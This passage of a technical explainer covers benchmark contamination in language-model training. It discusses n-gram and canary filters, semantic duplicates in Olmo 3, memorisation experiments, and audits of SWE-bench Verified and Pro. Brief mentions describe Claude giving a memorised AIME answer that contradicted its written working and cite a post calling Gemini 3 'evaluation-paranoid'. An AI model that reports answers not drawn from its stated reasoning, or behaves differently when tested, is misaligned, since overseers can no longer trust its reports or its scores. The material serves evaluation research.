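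A rule for finding overlap can remove too much or too little when applied to attack prompts. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a model that detects attacks, first compared texts by runs of four characters. Almost any two texts share some of these, so the rule removed 92–96% of the candidate training examples. Switching to runs of three words left a lot of overlap behind. A check after training found matches for 21.3% of one test that had been included in the search. Some other tests had been left out of the search, including a Russian prompt-injection test, where 27.1% of the items matched.

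*What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) measured how much such rules miss. Two reviewers, who did not know what any rule had decided, looked at pairs of training and test problems from 16 public mathematics datasets and six tests, and judged whether the training problem exposed the test problem. On three datasets that Xin set aside for the final check, exact matching found only 7% of the exposed pairs. Adding overlap rules, including one for texts that share at least half of their 13-grams, raised this to 30%, and 70% of the flags were correct. On the other datasets, the same combined rule found 26% of the exposed pairs, and only 18% of its flags were correct.

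Those percentages cover only pairs that at least one of Xin's detection methods found, so the true shares could be even lower. But publishers routinely screen such datasets before release and may already have removed the copies that were easiest to find. The low figures therefore describe the results of a second search better than those of a first.

A search that misses so many copies leaves most of the inflation in the score. In the earlier example, a fifth of the items leaked, and the model gets 60% of unseen items and 95% of leaked ones right. Discarding only 30% of the leaked items lowers its score from 67% to 65%, still above the 60% it would get without the leak.

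### What got past the filters for Claude Opus 4.5

In its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic describes three filters on the training data:

- It removed documents that contained five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from its tests. This works well for multiple-choice tests such as MMLU.
- For longer test items, it removed documents with more than 40% overlap in runs of 20 tokens.
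- It removed documents that contained known canary strings, in some cases along with associated documents.

Anthropic then searched the remaining data for fragments of the tests and inspected the results by hand. This confirmed low contamination for many tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions.

All three filters have gaps. A blog post that works through four questions gets past the five-pair rule. If someone changes three well-spaced words in a 100-word problem, only about 26% of its 20-word runs stay intact. Anthropic also doesn't specify whether the 40% is a share of the document's runs or the test item's. If it is the document's, a long web page could quote a whole problem and still get through.

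Anthropic found a failure while looking at Claude's answers to the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. One problem from the 2025 competition is to find the probability that a randomly chosen subset of the 15 divisors of 2,025 (3⁴ × 5²) has a least common multiple of 2,025. The answer is the sum of the numerator and denominator of that probability, written as a fraction in lowest terms.

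A subset qualifies if it contains at least one multiple of 3⁴ and at least one multiple of 5². The number of such subsets is

2¹⁵ − 2¹² − 2¹⁰ + 2⁸ = 27,904

Dividing by all 32,768 subsets gives 109/128, so the correct answer is 109 + 128 = 237.

Claude correctly reached 27,904 but then subtracted 1 for the empty set, which the count had already excluded. That gave 27,903/32,768, a fraction that can't be reduced, and its numerator and denominator add up to 60,671. Claude wrote out this sum but gave the result as 237.

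The right answer can't have come from the written working, so Anthropic took it as a sign of memorisation. Anthropic then found that the training data still contained reworded AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers. The filters had missed some of these documents partly because of differences in formatting.

On a 30-question test like the AIME, each memorised answer can add 3.3 percentage points to the score. Claude's arithmetic slip revealed this case. If it had recalled 237 and also written correct working, a reader of the transcript would have seen nothing wrong. This is one reason to run separate checks for memorised answers on the finished model.

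### K2-Horizon's search

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The team searched all its training data for items from 208 benchmarks, using a modified version of *Decon*, a free program from the Allen Institute for AI.

The program splits each test item into a question, an answer and, if there is one, a passage to read. It indexes 8-token runs instead of Decon's default 5-token runs, so a match needs a longer overlap. When a training document contains one of these runs, the program extends the match token by token and scores the result. Rare runs count for more, short items have to match more closely, and a match with the question alone scores lower than a match with the question and answer together. The team removed every document that scored 0.85 or higher.

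It did so only for the 18 benchmarks on which it reports results. Documents that matched only other benchmarks stayed in the data, so anyone who tests K2-Horizon on one of those should first check how much of it the models were trained on.

The team removed 88,625 documents that matched items in the 18 benchmarks. These documents contained 197,149 matches, counting each pairing of a document with a test item as one match. The totals exclude two datasets whose cleaning hadn't finished. The table shows the results for some of the benchmarks.

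| Test | Matches | Documents removed | Matches per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 117,227 | 66,296 | 1.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 49,468 | 32,728 | 1.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5,218 | 966 | 5.4 |
| Causal judgement task from BIG-Bench Hard | 565 | 32 | 17.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | none |

About 87% of the removed matches scored 0.95 or higher, so they were nearly exact copies. That may be because most copies on the web are exact, or because edited copies scored below 0.85 and stayed in the data. The team acknowledges that its search can't find paraphrased or translated items, which require other methods. The zero result for AIME 2025 is therefore weak evidence that the data was clean, since reworded questions from the same competition had escaped Anthropic's filters.

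### Why a low document rate can mislead

The highest match rate in any K2-Horizon dataset was 0.026% of documents. The rate is low mainly because the datasets are so large, and a low rate does not mean that little of a test has leaked. If one page in a corpus of a billion documents contains an entire test, the whole test has leaked at a match rate of 0.0000001%.

*FLUX* (2026) reports a search of about 62 million documents that found only 243 overlapping with nine tests, but these matched 517 test items. The paper calls the rate negligible relative to the size of the corpus. That is true, but 517 items may not be a negligible share of the tests.

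The number of matches doesn't settle the question either, because many documents may copy the same item. K2-Horizon's 5,218 matches with GSM8K could involve as few as six different questions or all 1,319 in the test. To estimate the leaked share, a developer needs to count the distinct test items with at least one match and divide by the total number of items in the test.

Even that share doesn't show how much the score changed. Yang and colleagues scored their model with and without the items they had flagged. Without them, its GSM8K score fell from 78.6% to 76.9%, as expected if the leak had helped. But its score on MBPP, a programming test, rose from 45.0% to 47.3%, so the model did worse on the flagged problems than on the rest. Either those problems were harder, or having seen similar text helped little.

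### How canary strings fail

A developer can avoid training on a test, without having a copy of it, by dropping every document that contains the test's canary string. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests published in 2022, popularised the idea, and many later tests also include its string. A filter for that string therefore also excludes tests the developer has never heard of.

If someone copies a question into a forum post, translates it or has a model rewrite it, the canary usually disappears. AIME problems come from a public competition, so people who write about them online have no reason to include a canary. Production logs also lack one when a test is built from them, because the conversations were logged before the test existed. Adding a canary to the finished test file doesn't mark the original logs or the same prompt typed by other users.

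Anthropic suggests that people who publish tests, or models' responses to them, should include canary strings. This would have helped with the model-written AIME answers in Anthropic's training data, provided that everyone who copied the answers kept the string.

Developers also have to choose to filter for canary strings. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro can reliably reproduce the BIG-bench canary. According to a follow-up, *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, Dave Orr confirmed that Google searches for the test questions instead of filtering for canaries. The follow-up objects that this misses tests Google didn't think to search for, models' reasoning about test problems, and people's discussions of the answers. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that searching for the questions is the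 stronger method because it works even when the canary is missing, but that they would prefer to use both.

Using both methods makes sense because they miss different documents. Question matching can find a copy that has lost its canary, and a canary search can find a page that paraphrases the question instead of quoting it.

A model that can reproduce a canary string must have been trained on it, but the documents containing it may not have included any test questions. The BIG-bench string, for example, also appears in blog posts about evaluations. Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce that string even though Anthropic says it removed documents containing it. The filter may have missed copies with unusual formatting, but nobody outside Anthropic can check.

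### Searching public text from outside

Outsiders can search the public web text on which many models train, though not a company's private training data. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds exact phrases in about 46 terabytes of this text. The text includes two public training sets, the Pile and DCLM-baseline, and several snapshots from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies much of the web.

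Searching that much text from start to finish for every query would be impractical. One solution is a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are then next to each other in the list, so a program can find and count them quickly. The list normally takes up several times as much space as the text. Infini-gram mini stores only every 32nd entry and computes the others from a compressed, rearranged copy of the text. This reduces the index to 44% of the size of the text, but queries are slower, taking up to about 25 seconds for a 1,000-character phrase.

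Xu and colleagues check a test item by taking the 50-character piece that starts at each word and calculating the share of these pieces that appear in the corpus. They call the item "dirty" if the share is at least 80% and "clean" if it is below 20%. In DCLM-baseline, 27.7% of the sampled MMLU questions and 32.6% of those from ARC-Challenge, a science test, were dirty.

A model then sorted the dirty items by what the matching documents contained. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of them appeared with the correct answer in the same form as in the test. In the January 2025 crawl, 58% did, and another 30.2% appeared without the answer. Only 1% to 3% were false matches, mostly very short questions such as "Where do you buy vegetables?" The search is sensitive to capital letters and small changes in wording, so it probably undercounts copies.

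In Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, the results for later crawls vary a lot. The table shows the share of dirty items in three successive crawls from 2025.

| Test | CC-2025-18 | CC-2025-21 | CC-2025-26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.7% | 74.2% | 7.3% |
| MGSM | 0.8% | 72.8% | 6.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 13.3% |
| MMLU | 11.5% | 11.7% | 9.2% |

MGSM consists of translated GSM8K questions, so the fact that both tests jumped at the same time suggests that a few pages containing large parts of both entered one crawl and were mostly missing from the next. By adding a single month's crawl, a developer could go from having almost none of the test in the training data to having most of it.

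An evaluator with a private test should run this kind of search on a local copy of the index. Pasting the items into a public website, or uploading them to have the results listed, would disclose them.

Outsiders can search the data an open model was trained on. If a test item appears in Common Crawl, the developer of a closed model could have trained on it, but may have filtered the page out. The model may also have been trained on an item that doesn't appear there, because its developer may have used licensed data, model-written text or users' conversations that no public index contains.

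## Reworded test items in an open training corpus: Olmo 3

N-gram filters miss thoroughly reworded test items. For *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Shuo Yang, Wei-Lin Chiang and others trained a model with 13 billion parameters on rephrased test items. According to Angulo and colleagues, the items evaded n-gram filters, and the small model's performance rose to the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

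That experiment added the reworded items on purpose. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for them in the public training data of Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. They count a training text as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the problem in the text is enough to solve the test item. Besides reworded items, this includes harder problems that contain the test problem and different problems that need the same algorithm.

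### Searching by meaning

Embedding models, like the one that sorted the prompts for Arena-Hard, give texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two lists a and b it is

(a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared numbers. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have a similarity of 0. Real embeddings are much longer lists, but the calculation is the same. Since it doesn't depend on shared words, the search could match a Python exercise on reversing the vowels in a word with a Java program that does the same thing.

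Spiesberger and colleagues embedded all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and a random 1% of its pretraining text, which took about two days on eight high-end GPUs. Nearly all of the about 260 gigabytes they embedded came from the 1% sample, so embedding the whole corpus would take roughly 100 times as long on the same GPUs.

For each item in two programming tests, the researchers took the 0.1% of texts most similar to it in each of five datasets. From these they picked 100, either the closest or at random. They used Gemini 3 Flash to check whether each text was a duplicate, and Gemini 3 Pro to recheck the ones it flagged. These checks were necessary because even among texts with a similarity above 0.8, only 60% to 85% were duplicates.

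For the other two tests, the researchers inspected the closest matches by hand or looked for exact copies.

| Test | Type of problem | Items with a duplicate in the searched data |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Short Python exercises | 100% |
| CodeForces | Competition programming | 75.9% |
| ZebraLogic | Logic grid puzzles | At least 49.5%, as exact copies |
| MuSR | Murder mysteries | None found |

Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and the first judge missed some duplicates that people had identified. But false matches raise the figures. In a check against human labels, the first judge marked 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs as duplicates. If it made that error independently on 100 candidates, an item with no duplicates would have a 99% chance of at least one false match. The second judge must have removed some false matches, but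 the published error rates cover only the first judge.

The MBPP result doesn't depend much on this, because about 90% of the items had a duplicate as their single closest match. For CodeForces that share was only 28.4%, and most of the rise to 75.9% came from checking further down the list. The first judge made no mistakes on 23 unrelated CodeForces pairs, but a judge with a 1% error rate could easily do the same, and that rate would give 63% of duplicate-free problems a false match.

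### What counts as a duplicate

The researchers also had a model classify 1,150 of the CodeForces pairs and 1,200 of the MBPP pairs by type.

| How the training text relates to the test item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Same problem, restated, paraphrased or translated | 27.1% | 30.4% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Opposite problem with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

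Fewer than a third of the pairs are the same problem reworded. In one of the other pairs, the MBPP item asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The search matched it with an exercise that asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. The well-known Kadane's algorithm solves both, but few people would call the exercise a leaked copy of the test.

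Existing filters would have removed few of the pairs, partly for the same reason. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced several published methods and ran them on the pairs. Anthropic's rules for Claude Opus 4.5 caught 0.78% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.04% of the MBPP pairs. GPT-3's 13-gram rule caught 6.09% and 0.10%, and all the methods together caught 10.87% and 0.57%. The Olmo team had already filtered the data, which probably lowered these figures.

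The ZebraLogic copies are a more ordinary failure. They were in the data for reinforcement learning, the last stage of Olmo 3's training. The Olmo team had reported the model's ZebraLogic score, which rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the increase. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

### What training on duplicates did

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues split three of the tests in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, then tested it on the original items from both halves. In the table, "seen" means the half with duplicates in training, and "unseen" means the other half. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions that Olmo 3 trained on.

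The MuSR duplicates in the table are new stories with the same culprit and line of reasoning but different clues about the innocent suspect. The ZebraLogic duplicates are paraphrased puzzles. The last row shows the effect of training on the most similar non-duplicate texts in the fine-tuning data.

| Training material | MuSR, seen / unseen | ZebraLogic, seen / unseen | MBPP, seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
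| No extra training | 66.0% | 36.9% | 46.4% |
| Exact copies | 87.9% / 87.3% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% |
| Semantic duplicates | 87.5% / 87.9% | 39.2% / 36.2% | 55.1% / 53.6% |
| Similar texts | 68.6% | 22.9% | 48.8% |

On MuSR, the model improved as much on unseen mysteries as on seen ones, by more than 20 points, so remembering particular stories contributed almost nothing. On MBPP, training on exact copies helped mostly with the copied items, while training on semantic duplicates helped with both the seen and unseen halves. The 7.2-point gain on the unseen MBPP items is uncertain because each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

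Paraphrasing the ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and combining paraphrases with other changes lowered the score to about 28%. This test is hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the puzzles, including many in the "unseen" half.

These experiments used far more duplicates than ordinary training data contains, so the researchers also tried a more realistic amount. About 40% of the sampled texts in MBPP's top 0.1% were duplicates, so each test item had about 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples (0.4 × 0.001). They applied this rate to MuSR by putting four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries into a set of 10,000 examples. The table shows accuracy after ten passes through the data.

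| Model | No duplicates, seen / unseen | Semantic duplicates, seen / unseen | Exact copies, seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 52.5% / 51.0% | 69.4% / 62.4% | 75.5% / 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.4% / 59.0% | 73.6% / 68.9% | 99.2% / 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 62.3% / 63.3% | 77.6% / 74.7% | 100.0% / 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the unseen mysteries by 10 to 11 points in all three models. For Olmo 3, there was no gap after five passes, and part of the gap after ten arose because the model trained without duplicates had got worse in between.

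It is also debatable whether the amount of duplicated material was realistic. Each mystery had only four duplicates, but together they made up 5% of the training set. The rate came from MBPP, whose exercises are so elementary that similar ones are common, whereas the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR.

This result shows that the usual way of estimating inflation, which multiplies the leaked share of the test by the accuracy gap between leaked and unseen items, can give a figure that is far too low. For Qwen3.5 with semantic duplicates, it gives 0.5 × (77.6 − 74.7), or about 1.5 points, but the model's accuracy on the whole test was about 13 points higher with the duplicates than without them. The estimate misses most of this increase because accuracy on the unseen items rose too.

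### Inflation or learning

Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation, meaning that a model improves on unseen items of the same test but not on related tests. After training on MuSR duplicates, Olmo 3 did no better on TrueDetective, another set of detective puzzles. The researchers regard the scores as confounded, because people read MuSR results as evidence of reasoning ability, and a model trained on murder mysteries will look better at reasoning than an equally capable model that wasn't.

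The opposing view is that a model that solves new problems has learned to solve them, like a student who passes a new exam after practising on past papers. Olmo 3's MuSR score also depended on the quality of the worked solutions it was trained on. The score rose to 87% when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them and to about 82% when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini did, which suggests that the model was learning how to reason through a mystery.

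The evidence that the gains were shallow is also weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the puzzles may have been too hard to show any improvement. The related test for ZebraLogic consisted of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. The related test for MBPP was HumanEval, another set of Python problems. The semantic duplicates raised accuracy on HumanEval from 55.3% to 67.0%, a larger gain than on MBPP itself.

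The experiments also don't show that duplication matters more than similarity. The corpus had no murder mysteries of the kind in MuSR, so the "similar texts" for MuSR were other kinds of text. The training stories also helped just as much with unseen mysteries, which they didn't duplicate. A fairer comparison would train one model on duplicates of test items and another on the same number of new mysteries.

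Whether the gain is inflation depends on what the score is supposed to measure. If a developer samples a test from production traffic to find out how well a model handles that traffic, the test should measure skill at common requests. But the gain is misleading if the developer quotes the same score as evidence of general reasoning. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that developers may want to train on every common task, but say that developers who do so should acknowledge that the test no longer measures performance on unfamiliar problems.

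### How many copies it takes

Exact copies of test items in pretraining data can raise a model's score without teaching it anything. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems that required the models to write out full solutions. Each model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter in total, so the copies replaced some of the web text.

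With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about the same as uncontaminated ones, but at around 100 copies, scores rose sharply. One copy of the test is about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text for the largest model (344 million parameters) and about 20% for the smallest (34 million). Even so, larger models benefited more from the same number of copies.

A single copy did affect the test loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct solutions a higher probability. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the curve

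loss = E + C₀ × C^(−α)

where C is the computing power used in training, C₀ and α are constants, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. Without copies, E was about 3.59. Almost every model trained on even one copy had a lower loss than that. If the curve holds far beyond these small models, one copy lowers the loss by more than any amount of extra computing power could. Yet the same models still couldn't write out the answers, so a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean a higher score.

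The gains came entirely from memorisation. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the models solved at most 0.04% of them, even with 316 copies in training. Olmo 3, by contrast, improved on unseen mysteries. The most likely reason for the difference is that the small models could solve almost no MATH problems to begin with, while Olmo 3 already solved two thirds of the mysteries and was then trained on worked solutions. Models of 344 million parameters are therefore a poor guide to how leaked items affect a capable model.

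Further training could weaken the effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained on up to 16 times as much text, all of it new, the copies of the test set became a smaller share of the total, and heavily contaminated models did worse on the test. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems improved test loss for models trained on fewer than ten copies and worsened it for models trained on more. But it usually improved even the contaminated models' loss on problems with changed numbers. These models were getting better at mathematics while forgetting the memorised solutions, so a worse test result after fine-tuning doesn't always mean that a model has lost ability.

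When a model chooses tokens at random, it is less likely to recite a long answer correctly than a short one. If it reproduces each token correctly with a probability of 99%, it has a 37% chance of completing a 100-token solution and a 2% chance of completing a 400-token one. Real models become more certain as they go along, but length still matters. The temperature setting controls how random the choices are, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely token. At that setting, heavily contaminated models recited long solutions almost as reliably as short ones. For the largest model with 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

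### What no search for test items can find

Even a perfect search for test items and their paraphrases would miss some contamination, because texts that don't contain the question may still have information that helps the model answer it. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five types of contamination by the safeguards each one gets around.

| Type | What reaches the model | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
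| Direct | The test item, in any wording | Keeping the test private, or removing copies from training data |
| Derivative | The document from which someone wrote the item | Tracking sources, or writing items that combine several sources |
| Temporal | The outcome that the item asks the model to predict | Asking about outcomes still unknown when training ended |
| Distributional | The pattern that the item follows | Changing names and numbers, or generating new items |
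| Acquired | The answer, found during the test | Isolating the model and reading its transcripts |

Keeping a test private prevents only direct contamination. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private genetics test based on published case reports. The questions have never been online, but a model trained on the reports may have memorized which gene caused which disease. Similarly, a test might involve predicting a disease gene from older evidence. If scientists identified the gene before the model's training ended, the model can recall the answer instead of predicting it.

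Tests built from production traffic have the same problems. Suppose a user asked in January who would win an election in March. A candidate model trained in June may have the result in its training data, so replaying that conversation no longer tests forecasting. If another user pasted a published article and asked for a summary, the training data may contain both the article and other people's summaries of it.

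Angulo and colleagues separate direct contamination from the other types by asking whether keeping the test private would have prevented the exposure. For many of the Olmo 3 duplicates, it wouldn't have. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that computes the volume of a sphere, and programmers would have written such functions without MBPP. The 100% figure for MBPP therefore shows that its exercises are common, not that the test leaked.

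Angulo and colleagues recommend a check for distributional contamination. Before scoring, the evaluator decides on changes that shouldn't affect difficulty, such as new names or an irrelevant extra sentence, then compares the model's scores on the original and altered items. A clear drop suggests that the model relied on a familiar template. The absence of a drop is weaker evidence, because the models trained on MuSR duplicates would probably pass. They did nearly as well on completely new mysteries as on the ones they had practised. To find out whether such a gain extends any further, the evaluator needs a related test. Spiesberger and colleagues advise choosing one on which the model already scores well above chance.

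Developers and evaluators rarely report such checks. Angulo and colleagues had two people examine system cards, papers that introduce benchmarks, and reports by outside evaluators. None of the 38 documents in the final analysis covered all five types, and none fully reported whether the test items came from public sources.

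## Checking a finished model for memorised answers: SWE-bench Verified

A search of the training data misses some leaks, and outsiders can't search a closed developer's data at all. Evaluators can also examine the finished model by questioning it to see whether it remembers test items, checking its answers for copied solutions, or rewriting the items to see whether its score falls.

OpenAI and Anthropic published checks of this kind in 2026. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI had helped to create, received the most attention. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports both leaked solutions and faulty tests in the benchmark.

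### From a GitHub issue to a test item

On GitHub, a code-sharing site, people report bugs and request features in posts called issues. A programmer who resolves an issue submits a pull request, a proposed change to the project's code, often with tests for the change. SWE-bench, first released in 2023, turns issues and pull requests from 12 open-source Python projects into tasks.

The model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own change. It doesn't see the tests or the gold patch, which is the fix that human programmers originally made. An automatic grader then runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The second passes both before and after a correct fix, so a failure there means the model's change has broken something else. The change has to pass every test in both sets.

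These items are real requests, like items from production traffic. But their answers have been on the public web since the projects adopted them, in code that many developers train models on.

Many of the original tasks were ambiguous or had unsuitable tests. OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and in August 2024 it released the 500 that passed as SWE-benchVerified. Scores on it became a standard figure in announcements of new models. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or flaws in the benchmark.

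### Tests that reject correct answers

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests require details that a correct solution doesn't need. One issue is a request for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to use type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which isn't mentioned in the issue, so a working solution that uses another name fails immediately. In another 26, the tests check for features that aren't in the task description. One task describes a single bug in a function of the mathematics library SymPy, but the original pull request fixed three issues and its tests cover all of them. The other seven tasks had various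 other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. Nobody audited the other 362 tasks, but o3 solved them consistently, so their tests accept at least some solutions.

Contamination and faulty tests are separate problems, but each makes the other worse, because memorisation helps most on the tasks where programming skill helps least. For example, if a test requires a function name that the task description doesn't give, a model that has memorised the gold patch can supply it, while a model that programs better but was never trained on the patch can only guess.

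If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks without remembering the fix, an uncontaminated model could score at most 83.6%. Later models have scored far higher. In July 2026, Anthropic reported 96.0% for Claude Opus 5, or about 20 failures. Even if all 20 were on faulty tasks, Opus 5 passed about 62 of the 82.

Such a score doesn't prove that the model remembered the answers. The engineers judged the faulty tasks extremely difficult or impossible, so some may be solvable, and o3 may have solved some of them in a few of its 64 attempts. A strong model can sometimes infer from the surrounding code what the hidden tests expect.

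GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which was one of the first signs of contamination. One of these tasks concerns Django, a web framework. Its tests require a new parameter called edit_only, which the issue doesn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2's chain of thought mentioned this parameter and included a guess that Django had added it around version 4.1 or 4.2. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had information from Django's release notes.

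Any programmer who uses Django could know the same thing. But this derivative contamination, which comes from an item's source material, still distorts a comparison with a model whose training data ended before Django 4.1.

### Questioning three models for recall

To find out how far the problem extended, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and it had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details. It could change the instructions, rephrase the question or supply the opening words of the reply, adapting its approach after each answer.

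After each turn, a grader judged how much new information about the task the model had revealed and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 had the answer and could have revealed it in its questions, so a second grader checked every strong case for leaks, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

All three models reproduced parts of the fix or the task text for some tasks. The clearest published example is from Gemini. Django's rules for usernames wrongly accepted a name that ended with a line break. The fix replaces one symbol with a stricter one in two places. Given only the task's ID, Gemini described the bug and wrote out the whole fix, with the correct file and line numbers. The ID contains only the project's name and the pull request number, so Gemini can't have worked out the answer from it.

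The other two published examples are weaker evidence than OpenAI suggests. GPT-5.2 received a hint that Django shouldn't query its database when the username is missing. It produced the two lines that the gold patch adds, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention. OpenAI describes this as the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines too early in the function, before the code that looks for the username under another field name. On a site that passes an email address instead of a username, its version could reject logins from people with valid accounts.

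Claude Opus 4.5 recited a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library. The gold patch deletes those lines, so they were in the library before the fix and are in the code given to any model that attempts the task. The recitation shows that Claude had learned some of Astropy's source code, but not that it had seen the fix.

### What recall proves

If a model reproduces details that it couldn't have guessed and that the questioner didn't reveal, its training data must have contained them, but this doesn't identify the source. Gemini could have learned the username fix from a copy of SWE-bench, from Django's own code or from a page that discusses either. The source matters for prevention, because filtering out every copy of SWE-bench would still leave the fix in Django's code, which developers will want to train on.

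A failure to recall proves much less. GPT-5 may not have found the right approach in 15 turns, or the model may have declined to recite code. The model may also remember a fix only when it sees the surrounding code, as it does during the test. Earlier exposure can also help a model that doesn't recite anything. After training on murder mysteries, Olmo 3 improved on similar ones it had never seen. Statistical membership tests look for traces of exposure that don't appear in what a model writes, but they have their own problems.

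OpenAI chose the three models because they don't reason at length before answering, and acknowledges that they probably differ in capability. A difference in how much they recalled would therefore be hard to interpret. A useful control, which OpenAI doesn't report, would be to question each model about tasks created after its training ended. The model can't remember those, so any "strong" rating from the grader would have to come from a good guess or a leak by the questioner.

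Even a perfect count of the remembered tasks wouldn't show how much the leak raised the score, because the model might have passed some of them anyway. Suppose a model remembers the fixes for 50 of the 500 tasks and passes all 50. The leak adds 1 point to its score if it would have passed 45 of them without it, but 8 points if faulty tests would have made it fail 40. Questioning the model would give the same result in both cases.

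OpenAI found evidence that models are more likely to succeed on tasks they have seen, but it doesn't publish the size of the difference or the number of tasks with strong recall. The difference alone wouldn't show that exposure caused the success, because the tasks they have seen may be easier than the rest.

### SWE-bench Pro and the withdrawn recommendation

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. Some evaluators kept the test but added a warning. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks and labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

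OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It also draws its tasks from the history of real projects, but requires longer changes across several files. The questioning procedure found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. This is encouraging, but longer patches are harder to reproduce even when a model has seen them just as often as short ones.

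The best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of this benchmark too. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two groups then reviewed those tasks:

- AI agents ran the code and investigated why models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
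- Software engineers, five to a task, found 249, or 34.1%.

From these results, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, because neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. The two counts are also not fully independent, because the engineers could read the automated analysis after forming their own view of each task.

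Not all of these faults lower scores. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The agents' review put the figure at 4.1%. The other broken tasks in the engineers' count make up about 25% of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible, no model could score above about 75%. The best score was 80.3%, so models must have passed some of them by inferring the hidden requirements or remembering them, but the audit doesn't show which.

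OpenAI attributes many of the faults to how the tasks were originally written. Programmers write issues for colleagues who can ask questions, and they write tests to confirm one change, not to judge every possible solution. The same problem would affect a benchmark built from a coding agent's real sessions. A user's request may depend on an earlier discussion, and the tests in the user's project may fit only the change the user accepted.

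OpenAI now favours benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. New tasks reduce contamination, but their tests can still be too strict. DeepSWE, for example, has 113 programming tasks written from scratch. For its September 2026 system card, Anthropic read Claude Fable 5.1's failed attempts at these tasks and found that hidden tests written for a single reference solution had rejected other solutions that were equally valid or more rigorous.

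### Removing suspect tasks at every threshold

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic accepted that the model had probably memorised some solutions, and checked whether the model would still outperform earlier ones without the suspect tasks.

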